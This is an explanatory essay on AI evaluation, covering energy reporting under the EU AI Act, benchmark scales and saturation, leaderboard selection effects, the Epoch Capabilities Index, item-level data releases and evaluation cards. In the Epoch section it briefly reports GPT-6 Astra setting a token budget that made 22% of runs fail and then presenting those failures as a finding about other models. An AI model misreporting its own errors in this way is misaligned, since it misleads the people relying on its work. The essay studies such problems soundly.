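Google reports that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Total energy use is the number of prompts multiplied by the mean energy per prompt. If the mean fell as much as the median, Gemini's total energy use would have fallen only if the number of prompts grew less than 33-fold.

Another objection is that efficiency increases use by making AI cheaper. This is called the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when the extra use outweighs the saving. Hausfather thinks this is happening with AI. Leading AI chips can do about 150 times as many calculations per joule as in 2016, yet AI's total energy use has kept growing.

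Patterson and colleagues cite a study which found that the computing capacity of data centres worldwide grew by 550% after 2010, while their energy use grew by only 6%. McKibben, in *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, recalls an incorrect 1999 prediction by the American coal industry that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020.

Efficiency kept pace with demand in these examples, but it may not do so for AI. Yang and Armour cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centres' electricity use will more than double between 2024 and 2030, with AI as a major cause.

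Growth in total energy use does not prove that efficiency caused it, since people also use AI more because it has become more capable. To measure the rebound, researchers would need to estimate how much people would have used AI without the efficiency gains. Hausfather calculates that his 170 kWh would have been 950 kWh on hardware from 2020, but that assumes he would have used AI just as much, which is the point in dispute. Similarly, Oviedo and colleagues hold the number of queries at a billion when they estimate that better efficiency could cut energy use from 1.7 GWh a day to 0.8.

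The fall in energy per prompt is good evidence that the same prompts now need less electricity, but only total figures can show whether overall electricity use or emissions fell. Emissions totals also depend on the accounting method. According to Elsworth and colleagues, Google's market-based emissions from electricity fell between 2023 and 2024 although its electricity use grew. Its market-based carbon intensity fell by 30%, but its location-based intensity fell by only 6%, so location-based emissions would have risen if electricity use grew by more than about 6%.

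### Energy documentation in EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which they must give to the authorities on request but need not publish. *Annex XI* (2024) to the Act lists the contents, including the computing resources and time used for training and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used.

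This leaves out much of the environmental impact. The Green Software Foundation points out that the Act does not require providers to measure carbon emissions and does not cover those from manufacturing. Emissions also depend heavily on where a model is trained. The OLMo developers used a carbon intensity of 0.610 kg per kWh for a model trained in Australia and cite 0.024 for another trained using hydroelectric power. A provider that documented 1,000 MWh for training could therefore have caused between 24 and 610 tonnes of emissions, before overhead.

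The Act also does not clearly cover the energy used to run a model. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) describes this energy as previously unaddressed and proposes an interpretation of the Act that would include it. It also finds that the Act fails to address indirect emissions from applications of AI, such as those that would result if a model helped a company extract more oil.

By late 2026 the duty to document energy use was in force, but the European Commission was still working out how to measure that use. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission consulted on a study covering training and use. The responses will inform a measurement framework and the design of a possible energy and emissions label for AI. According to MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*, the Commission would probably need new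 legislation to make such a label compulsory, since it lacks a legal basis for one under the AI Act.

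## Using scores to track progress

Scores can show that AI has progressed only if newer and older models are measured on the same scale. The items, answer key, metric and set-up must stay fixed, or the evaluator must work out how much each change affected the score. When Epoch AI corrected faulty problems in FrontierMath in June 2026, the same models scored higher. A chart that combined an older model's score on the original version with a newer model's score on the corrected version would therefore overstate progress.

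The choice of scale also affects whether progress appears to be slowing. Suppose four successive models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a benchmark whose items are all equally difficult. The gains shrink from 23 percentage points to 15 and then 7. But in the one-parameter form of item response theory, the four scores correspond to abilities 0, 1, 2 and 3 units above the difficulty of the items, so ability has grown by the same amount each time. Anyone who claims that progress is slowing needs a reason to prefer the percentage scale.

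### Why rankings can outlast scores

A claim that one model is better than another needs only the right order, which many errors leave intact. Take a test of yes-or-no questions in which a share e of the reference answers is wrong, and suppose the mistakes are unrelated to which questions a model gets right. A model with true accuracy a then scores

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a.

If 10% of the answer key is wrong, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 82% and 74%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still ranks first, and with enough questions it would do so for any error rate below 50%. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that when annotators are unreliable, the best way to rank models is to collect only one label per item, which lets the same effort cover more items.

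Harder items can lower every score without changing how the models rank, as happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set. Rankings are less reliable when an error affects some models more than others, for example when a model acting as judge marks one model's persuasive wrong answers as correct.

### Raji and Hardt on what benchmarks show

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to treating benchmark scores as progress towards general abilities such as "language understanding". The title refers to a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

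1. A test of a general ability would need tasks chosen systematically, with reference to a theory of that ability.
2. The creators of influential benchmarks mostly used what was convenient.
3. Every dataset is finite and reflects a particular place, language and time.
4. Making the dataset bigger doesn't remove these limits.
5. A high score is therefore not a measure of progress towards the general ability.

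Their main examples are ImageNet, a collection of labeled images, and GLUE, a set of English language tasks. ImageNet's creators took their categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database built for another purpose. About 45% of the images came from the United States and 1% from China. GLUE's creators asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and narrowed them down largely by practical criteria, such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve.

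The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks in an essay that introduces his book on the subject, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He lists the usual criticisms, including that results often don't transfer to the real world, and accepts them all. His own argument is this:

1. Benchmarks had little theory behind them, and researchers ignored the theory there was by publishing test sets that statisticians would have locked away.
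2. Progress in AI has been real, and competition on benchmarks was the main way it came about.
3. Benchmarks have therefore worked, in some sense.
4. What they reliably provide is rankings of models, which carry over from one dataset to another even though accuracies don't.

The evidence for the fourth premise comes mainly from image classification. Model rankings on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, largely agree with rankings on ImageNet, and ImageNet rankings agree with those on many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different from it as they could make it. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era from scratch on ImageNot, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

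Much of this is compatible with what Raji and colleagues wrote. They deny that a score measures general ability, while Hardt defends using models' ranking on one dataset to predict their ranking on another. Raji and colleagues also accept that benchmarks are useful and that deep learning could not have taken off without ImageNet.

Raji and colleagues disagree with Hardt about how much a benchmark's content matters. They want benchmarks to test concrete tasks in a stated context, and they consider an arbitrary collection a poor guide for research. Hardt thinks that telling one breed of spaniel from another was enough to show which designs were better. ImageNot is strong evidence for Hardt's view, but only about learning methods, because the researchers retrained every design on the new data. A trained classifier that did well on ImageNet might still do badly on other images.

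The experiment also compared only designs that people had developed. Raji and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks steer researchers away from alternatives, as happened in the 1960s when work on chess led AI researchers to focus on searching deep trees of possible moves. Nobody can test what else would have emerged in the 2010s without ImageNet, so the field's success doesn't show that benchmarks were the best way to organise it. Hardt calls that success "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson".

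He is also less confident about language models. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the writer John Pavlus summarises his view that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". Developers now train models on different and often undisclosed data, so some models are better prepared for a test than others. Benchmarks also combine many tasks, which makes rankings less stable. As models become better than the people who grade them, evaluators turn to model judges, whose grades need correcting with human ones. Once the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would.

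### When the best models tie

A ranking stops being useful when the top models score almost the same. Researchers once used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to test new methods, but Freiesleben and Zezulka report that current methods classify about 99.87% of the digits correctly. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and many of the classic science, mathematics and coding tests are now saturated too.

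In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text-only benchmarks to find out how common this is. Most came from widely cited papers or from 61 reports that large AI developers had published since 2022. The team added others, such as benchmarks in several languages, to fill gaps. They call a benchmark saturated if it can't reliably separate the top models and those models' scores are close to the highest that seems achievable. They call a tie at lower scores stagnation, because a new kind of model might break it.

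Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. For a benchmark with n items,

SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n),

saturation index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²).

The index is 1 when the top five models have the same score and approaches 0 as their scores move apart. The team counts 0.7 or more as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. The usual formula divides the variance by n, the number of test items, but the team divided by √n to keep a few very large test sets from dominating. If the best model scores 95% on 1,000 items and the fifth scores 93%, the index is 0.89, which is high, but with the usual formula it would be 0.03. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the usual formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five. The benchmarks' order changed little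 (a rank correlation of 0.92), so the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated. The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling.

A benchmark's age and number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The share of highly saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those over five, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula includes the number of items. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with open-ended answers. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than others of similar age.

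Keeping the test items private made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If each had the same 48% chance of saturation as the whole sample, there would be a 7% chance that none of the four would saturate, so even that result would have been weak evidence that privacy helps. There is also reason to expect little effect, because any fixed test eventually becomes too easy for a model that keeps getting better at the task. Private items do stop models from memorising the answers, which can preserve what a score means.

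Saturation is good news if a benchmark is valid and the models have mastered the task, but it can also occur because the scoring hides differences that the tasks could reveal. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) rescores published runs of eight agent benchmarks and attributes much of their saturation to pass/fail grading. If a task is to speed up a program and the pass mark is twice the original speed, an agent that makes it 20 times as fast gets the same mark as one that only doubles it. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, the contest scores separate the top ten agents, but all ten tie if passing only requires beating the median human.

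Raising the pass mark would only postpone the problem, so Hu recommends giving partial credit based on the ratio between an agent's result and a reference result. In a rerun of Terminal-Bench, models that tied on pass/fail grading differed more than tenfold on the quantity being graded. This method works for tasks whose results can be measured on a scale, such as speed, but not for questions with one right answer.

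Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing benchmarks regularly, including with items written to make current models fail. But Hardt's institute reports a proof that progress can stall after a few rounds on benchmarks that keep adding such items. Scores from before and after a refresh also can't be compared directly, so evaluators need to run some of the same models on both versions to relate the two sets of scores.

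### Competition for high scores

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A developer can raise a model's score by making the model more capable or by preparing it for the test. Suppose that, without preparation, a weaker model would score 70% on a benchmark and a stronger one 75%. If heavy preparation raises the weaker model's score to 80% and light preparation raises the stronger model's to 77%, the weaker model will rank first. Hardt's solution is to train every model on the same task-specific data before testing, so that all are equally prepared. Evaluators can do this with models whose weights are public, but often not with commercial ones.

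A test set also loses value as people reuse it. In the 1980s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored competitions in speech recognition and machine translation in which a referee scored everyone's entries. Raji and colleagues recount that researchers went from getting results twice a year to testing every hour. Faster testing helped them, but it also gave them more opportunities to get a good score by luck. If a developer tries 100 useless changes, and each independently shifts the score by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of them will look about 2.5 points better on average. These lucky gains can add up over the years, though almost a decade of reuse hardly affected how models ranked on ImageNet.

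Leaderboards can reward a similar kind of selection. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models, and the votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result, and that Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

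If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 6 points, the highest would be about 12 points too high on average. On the Arena's scale, a lead of d points means a

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

chance of winning a vote, so 12 points corresponds to 51.7%. Users would barely notice the difference, but it could decide which of two closely matched models ranks first.

The Arena's operators said the paper contained errors and questionable analysis. They argued that it was not unfair for one company to test more models, since any company could do the same, and that there was no point in publishing scores for models the public couldn't use. If every company may submit more models, the Arena isn't favouring any of them, but a company that can afford to build 27 versions still has a statistical advantage. Part of that advantage may be deserved, since some versions really are better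 than others, and the part due to luck shrinks if the published model keeps collecting new votes.

The rewards for a high rank extend beyond prestige. Nick Heiner said in a talk that people had bet millions of dollars on the Arena's results, according to a summary by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026). In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that well-funded companies increasingly gain the benefits of topping leaderboards and also influence the tests. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, but this stayed secret until the company announced o3 with a striking score on the benchmark. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. The funding created a conflict of interest, but it does not show that OpenAI broke its promise. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, admitted that the Llama 4 results were "fudged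 a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks.

### Combining several scores

An overall ranking needs a rule for combining scores, and the rule can determine the winner. Here are two invented models:

| | Accuracy | Robustness | Cost of 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | $2 |
| Model B | 80 | 80 | $5 |

To include cost in a total, the evaluator has to turn it into a score, for instance by starting at 100 and deducting 10 points per dollar. Model A then scores 80 for cost and model B scores 50. The total is a weighted average:

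| Weights (accuracy, robustness, cost) | Deduction per dollar | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 10 points | **76** | 74 |
| 30%, 60%, 10% | 10 points | 71 | **77** |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 5 points | 78 | **79** |

B comes first if robustness gets more weight. It also comes first if the deduction for cost is halved and the original weights are kept, because the conversion from dollars to points is a hidden weight. The choice of positive weights can affect the order only when neither model is better on all three properties. People who use models for different things have good reasons to weight those properties differently.

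Averaging raw scores across tasks also causes problems. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) warns that failing one task can drag down the average of a model that is good at the others. A point can also matter more on one task than on another. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who noted that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

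Averaging ranks avoids comparing points across tasks, but it makes the result depend on which other models are included. Suppose A beats B on three tasks and B beats A on two. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Now add a weak model, C, which comes last on the three tasks A won but finishes between B and A on the other two. A's average rank falls to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top models in this way, and that rankings become more sensitive to such irrelevant changes as the tasks become more diverse.

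### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks using a method like two-parameter item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. The method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from published scores. Models don't all have to take the same benchmarks, as long as the benchmarks they take overlap enough. An old model and a new one can share a scale even if every benchmark is too hard for the old one or too easy for the new one, because models released in between connect them. The index can therefore track progress after individual benchmarks saturate.

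Using a single index means assuming that one number describes a model's capability. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. The estimates can also change as new results come in, which may be why Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166. A two-point lead is therefore weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

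Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks and graded the results against the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models may have met the easier criteria, so the average doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to doing the job. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

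The next round, in November, included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had since reached the top of the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard.

This is good evidence that a model can top the index and still be unable to do a particular job to a professional standard. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is partly because benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them, while Epoch's own work often calls for judgement.

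A test this small is much weaker evidence about which model is best at work overall. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap over October's 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5, so a lead of less than about 15 points could easily be chance. The winner also depends on which jobs a test covers. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, although they found it bad at software engineering. They chose the fields where they expect AI to matter most and left out others, such as government, so their ranking reflects a choice of weights too.

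The index may still track progress over the years despite the November result, because a model can fall short of an employee's standard and still be far ahead of models from 2023. To check how well the index predicts performance at work, Epoch would need to grade models from several generations on the same tasks. That will be harder if the tasks keep changing. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If evaluators keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score on the rest can stay flat while the models improve.

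## Using scores to understand and document models

Two models with the same overall score can fail on completely different cases. Understanding a model means knowing which behaviours it shows, and on which kinds of case, well enough to predict what it will do with new ones. Take two invented models that read invoices, each tested on 100 typed and 100 handwritten ones:

| | Typed | Handwritten | Average |
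|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Model B | 60% | 90% | 75% |

Models A and B have the same average score, but which one is better for a company depends on its invoices. If nine-tenths of them are typed, the company can expect A to read 91% correctly and B 63%. If nine-tenths are handwritten, it can expect 59% from A and 87% from B.

### Finding out where a model fails

Evaluators can break results down by any category they have recorded, such as language, subject or length. Error analysis starts instead with the cases the model got wrong, which someone reads and sorts by apparent cause. If 30 of the 40 typed invoices that model B misread had their totals on a second page, the problem may be long invoices rather than typed ones.

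Smaller groups make the results less certain. Model B's 60% on 100 typed invoices has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Searching through many categories also turns up differences that are due only to chance. If two models are equally good in all of 20 independent categories, testing each category at the standard 5% significance level will produce one false difference on average. Patterns found in error analysis therefore need to be checked on new cases.

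Statistics can also reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives an example from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tests. One of its tasks is meant to measure basic deduction. For example, given that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, the model must work out what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped about 1,000 such items by which models tended to get them right, and the groups largely matched the correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. The third group contained nearly all the items with the answers "mouse" and "cat".

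If the task measured only deduction, accuracy shouldn't depend on which animal is the correct answer. Some models are probably biased towards certain animals, perhaps because people are often afraid of wolves. An average score over the whole task would mix this bias with reasoning ability.

### Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

Categories like "typed" and "handwritten" don't help much to predict how a model will do on a different job. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, proposed describing every task by the same set of demands. They published the work in *Nature* under the same title in 2026.

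Eighteen rubrics are used to rate each test item from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need for it. For example, a classic psychology puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. It might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities. A nineteenth measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

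OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of the items and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good.

The team then tested 15 language models on the items and estimated each model's ability on each scale. To estimate knowledge of natural science, for example, they used only items on which no other demand was rated higher. They fitted an S-shaped curve, as in item response theory, and took a model's ability to be the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Unlike in item response theory, an item's difficulty comes from a written rubric, so adding or removing other models doesn't change the estimate.

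Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant items correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that filling the test with copies of its 699 hardest items would lower the score to below 40% but leave the estimated ability at 4.3.

The profiles help explain results that otherwise look contradictory. One small reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 59.1% on the science benchmark GPQA and 13.3% on a set of hard olympiad problems, although all three were presented as tests of reasoning. The model scored between 4.2 and 4.5 for quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K item demands 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while the olympiad problems demand about 4 or 5. GPQA demands less reasoning than the olympiad problems but a lot of scientific knowledge.

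Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check whether the 20 benchmarks measured what their creators claimed. A benchmark passed if its items covered a wide enough range of the claimed demands and required little of anything else. None passed, including MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation whose items differed mainly in how much text a model had to search through. The team chose the passing thresholds itself, and a few benchmarks might pass under looser ones.

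To predict results on single items, the researchers trained a separate program for each language model on the 19 ratings of each item and whether the model got the item right. They evaluated the programs' predictions with the AUC.

| Items to predict | AUC | Average error in predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Items from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
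| Items from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

Predicting success from a model's average score would give an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing, because the prediction is the same for every item. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question did about as well as the ratings on familiar tasks and slightly worse on unfamiliar ones, where its AUC was 0.79. The main advantage of the ratings is therefore that people can read them and see why the program predicts a failure.

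An AUC of 0.75 still means that when the program compares an item the model will get right with one it will get wrong, it puts them in the wrong order a quarter of the time. The results also predate current models. The best of the 15 was OpenAI's o1, which got 84% of the items right, and the collection has few good items at level 5 or above. Current models may succeed at nearly everything in it, in which case evaluators could only guess their abilities by extending the curve. The team says the scales will need higher levels. *Scales++* (2025), by another team, uses 16 of the scales to pick small sets of items so that evaluation takes less computation.

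### The case for publishing every answer

All of this work requires more than a benchmark's average score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should normally publish each item, the exact input, the model's answer and that answer's score, all in a common format. The paper demonstrates this with OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

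Such data allows several checks on validity. The simplest is difficulty, the share of models that get an item right. Another is discrimination, which shows whether an item separates strong models from weak ones:

rᵢ = correlation(xᵢ, tᵢ),

where xᵢ is each model's score on item i and tᵢ is its total on all the other items. For one item in MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, this correlation was 0.84. For two others it was near zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the exam did worse on these items. A wrong answer key could cause that, as could an ambiguous question. So could an item that tests something different from the rest, which is why a low correlation is a reason to read an item and not to delete it automatically.

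The researchers also checked MMLU-Pro, which was designed to be harder and cleaner than MMLU. A smaller share of its items had low discrimination, but many of its items were very easy for the 72 newer models tested. The two benchmarks were tested on different models, so the comparison isn't exact.

Another check is to look at a benchmark's internal structure, meaning which items models tend to get right together. In MMLU-Pro, the main groups of items seemed to reflect kinds of thinking, such as multi-step calculation or recalling facts, more than school subjects. The names for these groups are tentative, since GPT-5 suggested them and the researchers revised them. If the names are right, reporting MMLU-Pro scores by subject may miss the differences between models that matter most.

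An obvious objection to publishing test items is contamination, since developers can then more easily train on them, by accident or on purpose. The paper replies that developers need to know what the items are to remove them from their training data, and that published answers help outsiders investigate suspicious results. That helps with honest mistakes, but publication also helps developers who want to cheat. The stronger reply is that evaluators can keep some items secret, publish others after a delay, or give access only to registered researchers. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet established how well these safeguards work.

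Privacy is another problem, for example when test items come from patients' records or users' conversations. Registering researchers doesn't remove a legal duty to protect such data, and the proposal covers only what evaluators can release legally and ethically. Releasing only lists of which items each model got right, without the text, would still be useful. Researchers could calculate each item's discrimination or compare two models on the same items, though they couldn't analyze the errors.

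Publication also takes time and money. Evaluators already have the models' answers, so they don't need to run the models again, but they must convert, check and upload the data. A common format and shared software reduce that work. Storage and maintenance still need funding for years, as the paper acknowledges.

### From model cards to system cards

Most people who choose or regulate models rely on documentation rather than analysing millions of answers themselves. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a standard template that covers matters such as a model's intended use, evaluation results and known limitations.

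A model in use is usually part of a larger system that includes other software and an interface. System cards, which researchers at Meta described in 2022, explain how such a system works as a whole. Reuel and colleagues report that model and system cards have become fairly standard in model releases, but that the cards differ in which evaluations they include.

### What developers leave out

For the same study, Reuel and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders, 17 came entirely from developers, and 20 contained developers' results for both their own models and other companies' models. The search ended in October 2025.

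The team rated how much detail each report gave on seven kinds of social impact: bias, sensitive content (such as hate speech), unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. The ratings ran from 0 to 3:

| Rating | What the report contains | Invented example for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No evaluation | No mention of bias |
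| 1 | A vague mention | "We check our model for bias" |
| 2 | A concrete result with little about the method | "Our model scores 85% on a bias test" |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand the result | The score with the test items, metric, procedure and limitations |

For environmental and financial costs, a report could earn a 1 just by naming the chips and stating how long they ran. Two people independently rated 390 of the entries and gave the same rating 85% of the time.

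Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' 2.64. Part of that gap comes from how the study counted. A developer that didn't mention privacy got a 0 for it, but an outside study of bias that left out privacy did not. The published figures imply that the 186 release reports averaged 0.56 overall, left out two-thirds of the topics, and averaged about 1.7 on the topics they did address, which is still well below 2.64. Peer review may also explain part of the gap, since most of the outside papers had passed it and it tends to demand more detail than a product launch does.

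The ratings measure how fully a report describes an evaluation, not whether the evaluation was good. A developer could get a 3 for bias by fully describing a test that mostly measures reading comprehension, as BBQ accuracy may.

Reporting on the environment and bias has become less detailed. These yearly averages for release reports combine the study's quarterly figures:

| Year | Models | Environmental costs | Bias |
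|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Some companies began reporting less, though the arrival of new, less forthcoming developers could also have lowered the averages. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT and its first two Llama models, but only vaguely for its latest release in the study. Google and Anthropic showed similar declines. The average for bias reporting recovered to 1.09 in the last quarter, although that figure covers only 11 models.

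To find out why, the researchers interviewed ten people: five at companies, two at non-profits, two in academia and one at a civil society organisation. One company employee said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company played it down because of the political climate. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies kept quiet to avoid looking bad. One interviewee said evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or are required by regulation. Others mentioned shortages of staff and good tests. Sensitive content gets more attention because an offensive answer can embarrass the company.

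Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are. A lack of good methods may explain why developers don't report on privacy or labour, but it is a poor explanation for the lack of environmental reporting, since developers used to do more of it.

### What outsiders can and cannot measure

Outsiders fill some of these gaps much better than others. For each topic, the table compares the number of outside results in the study with the share of release reports that omitted that topic.

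| Topic | Results from outsiders | Release reports that left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 1,388 | 50% |
| Bias | 465 | 67% |
| Unequal performance | 386 | 65% |
| Financial costs | 164 | 54% |
| Privacy | 162 | 83% |
| Environmental costs | 154 | 59% |
| Labour | 0 | 92% |

Anyone who can send a model questions can test it for bias, but the answers don't show the conditions under which people labelled its data. To assess those conditions, an outsider would need to know how many people did the labelling, in which countries and for what pay. Usually only the developer and its contractors know that.

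Outsiders can measure only some of a model's energy use. If a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can run the model on their own chips and measure the electricity. The study found 18 environmental results from outside evaluators for Alibaba, whose models in the sample were all open, and none for Anthropic, whose models were all closed. Even for an open model, working out the energy used in training requires records that only the developer or its computing supplier has. One interviewee complained that some suppliers won't even give a data centre's postcode, which an evaluator would need to estimate emissions. The EU requires developers to document energy use, but they need only show the documents to the authorities, not the public.

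When developers publish results also matters. Their later reports tended to be more thorough than those at release, but fairness results for GPT-3.5 came out a year and a half after the model did, when many people had already chosen to use it.

### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, proposes a way to bring the scattered information together. It describes a public website that combines records of what a benchmark contains, how someone ran it, and which model they tested.

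To decide what a card should include, the team searched for papers about good evaluation practice and narrowed 748 candidates to 52, published between 2020 and 2025. Two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations, which the team grouped into five stages, from designing an evaluation to publishing and maintaining it. The team also interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists about what they needed. The cards cover only information likely to appear in published sources, because few people had used earlier templates that required filling in long forms.

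Each score on a card has a full address. A claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH", for example, leads to accuracy on one section of MATH-500, a particular version of that benchmark. The cards also flag four things:

- **Reproducibility:** whether the source gives the settings needed to repeat the test.
- **Completeness:** how much of the benchmark's documentation exists.
- **Provenance:** whether the developer or an outsider reported the score.
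- **Comparability:** whether scores from different sources disagree, and how their set-ups differed.

The team applied this to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold.

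The last figure is a good reason not to rely on a single source, but 181 cases are a tiny and probably unusual part of the collection. Evaluators may also disclose more than the missing settings suggest, since the website's sources may have missed details published elsewhere. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the cards call for, partly because the team had ready-made descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks.

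### One report, two readers

A complete and accurate summary can still be the wrong one for its reader. Suppose a developer reports that its banking assistant answers 94% of questions correctly, averaged over ten languages. The assistant scores 96% in nine of them and 76% in the tenth, and it had a search tool during the test.

| | What the reader needs to know | Why the report falls short |
|---|---|---|
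| A regulator | Whether any group of customers gets much worse service, and whether anyone independent has checked | The average hides the 76%, and the only source is the developer |
| A bank choosing an assistant | How well it answers questions about the bank's own products, in its customers' languages, and at what price | The questions were general, the bank may not allow the search tool, and the report gives no cost |

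A single document with every detail would not suit both readers either. The policy specialists Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that people in their field have little time to piece together technical results. Evaluation Cards therefore have two views of the same record. The research view lists each missing setting, while the summary view might show only that nobody has documented how the model was prompted. The summary also covers what the benchmark measures, its main weakness and its intended use.

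This split is between technical and non-technical readers, so the regulator and the bank would probably both start with the summary. There they would see that only the developer had reported the score. But if the developer had published only the average, the regulator wouldn't find the 76% in either view, and the bank would still have to test the assistant on its own customers' questions.
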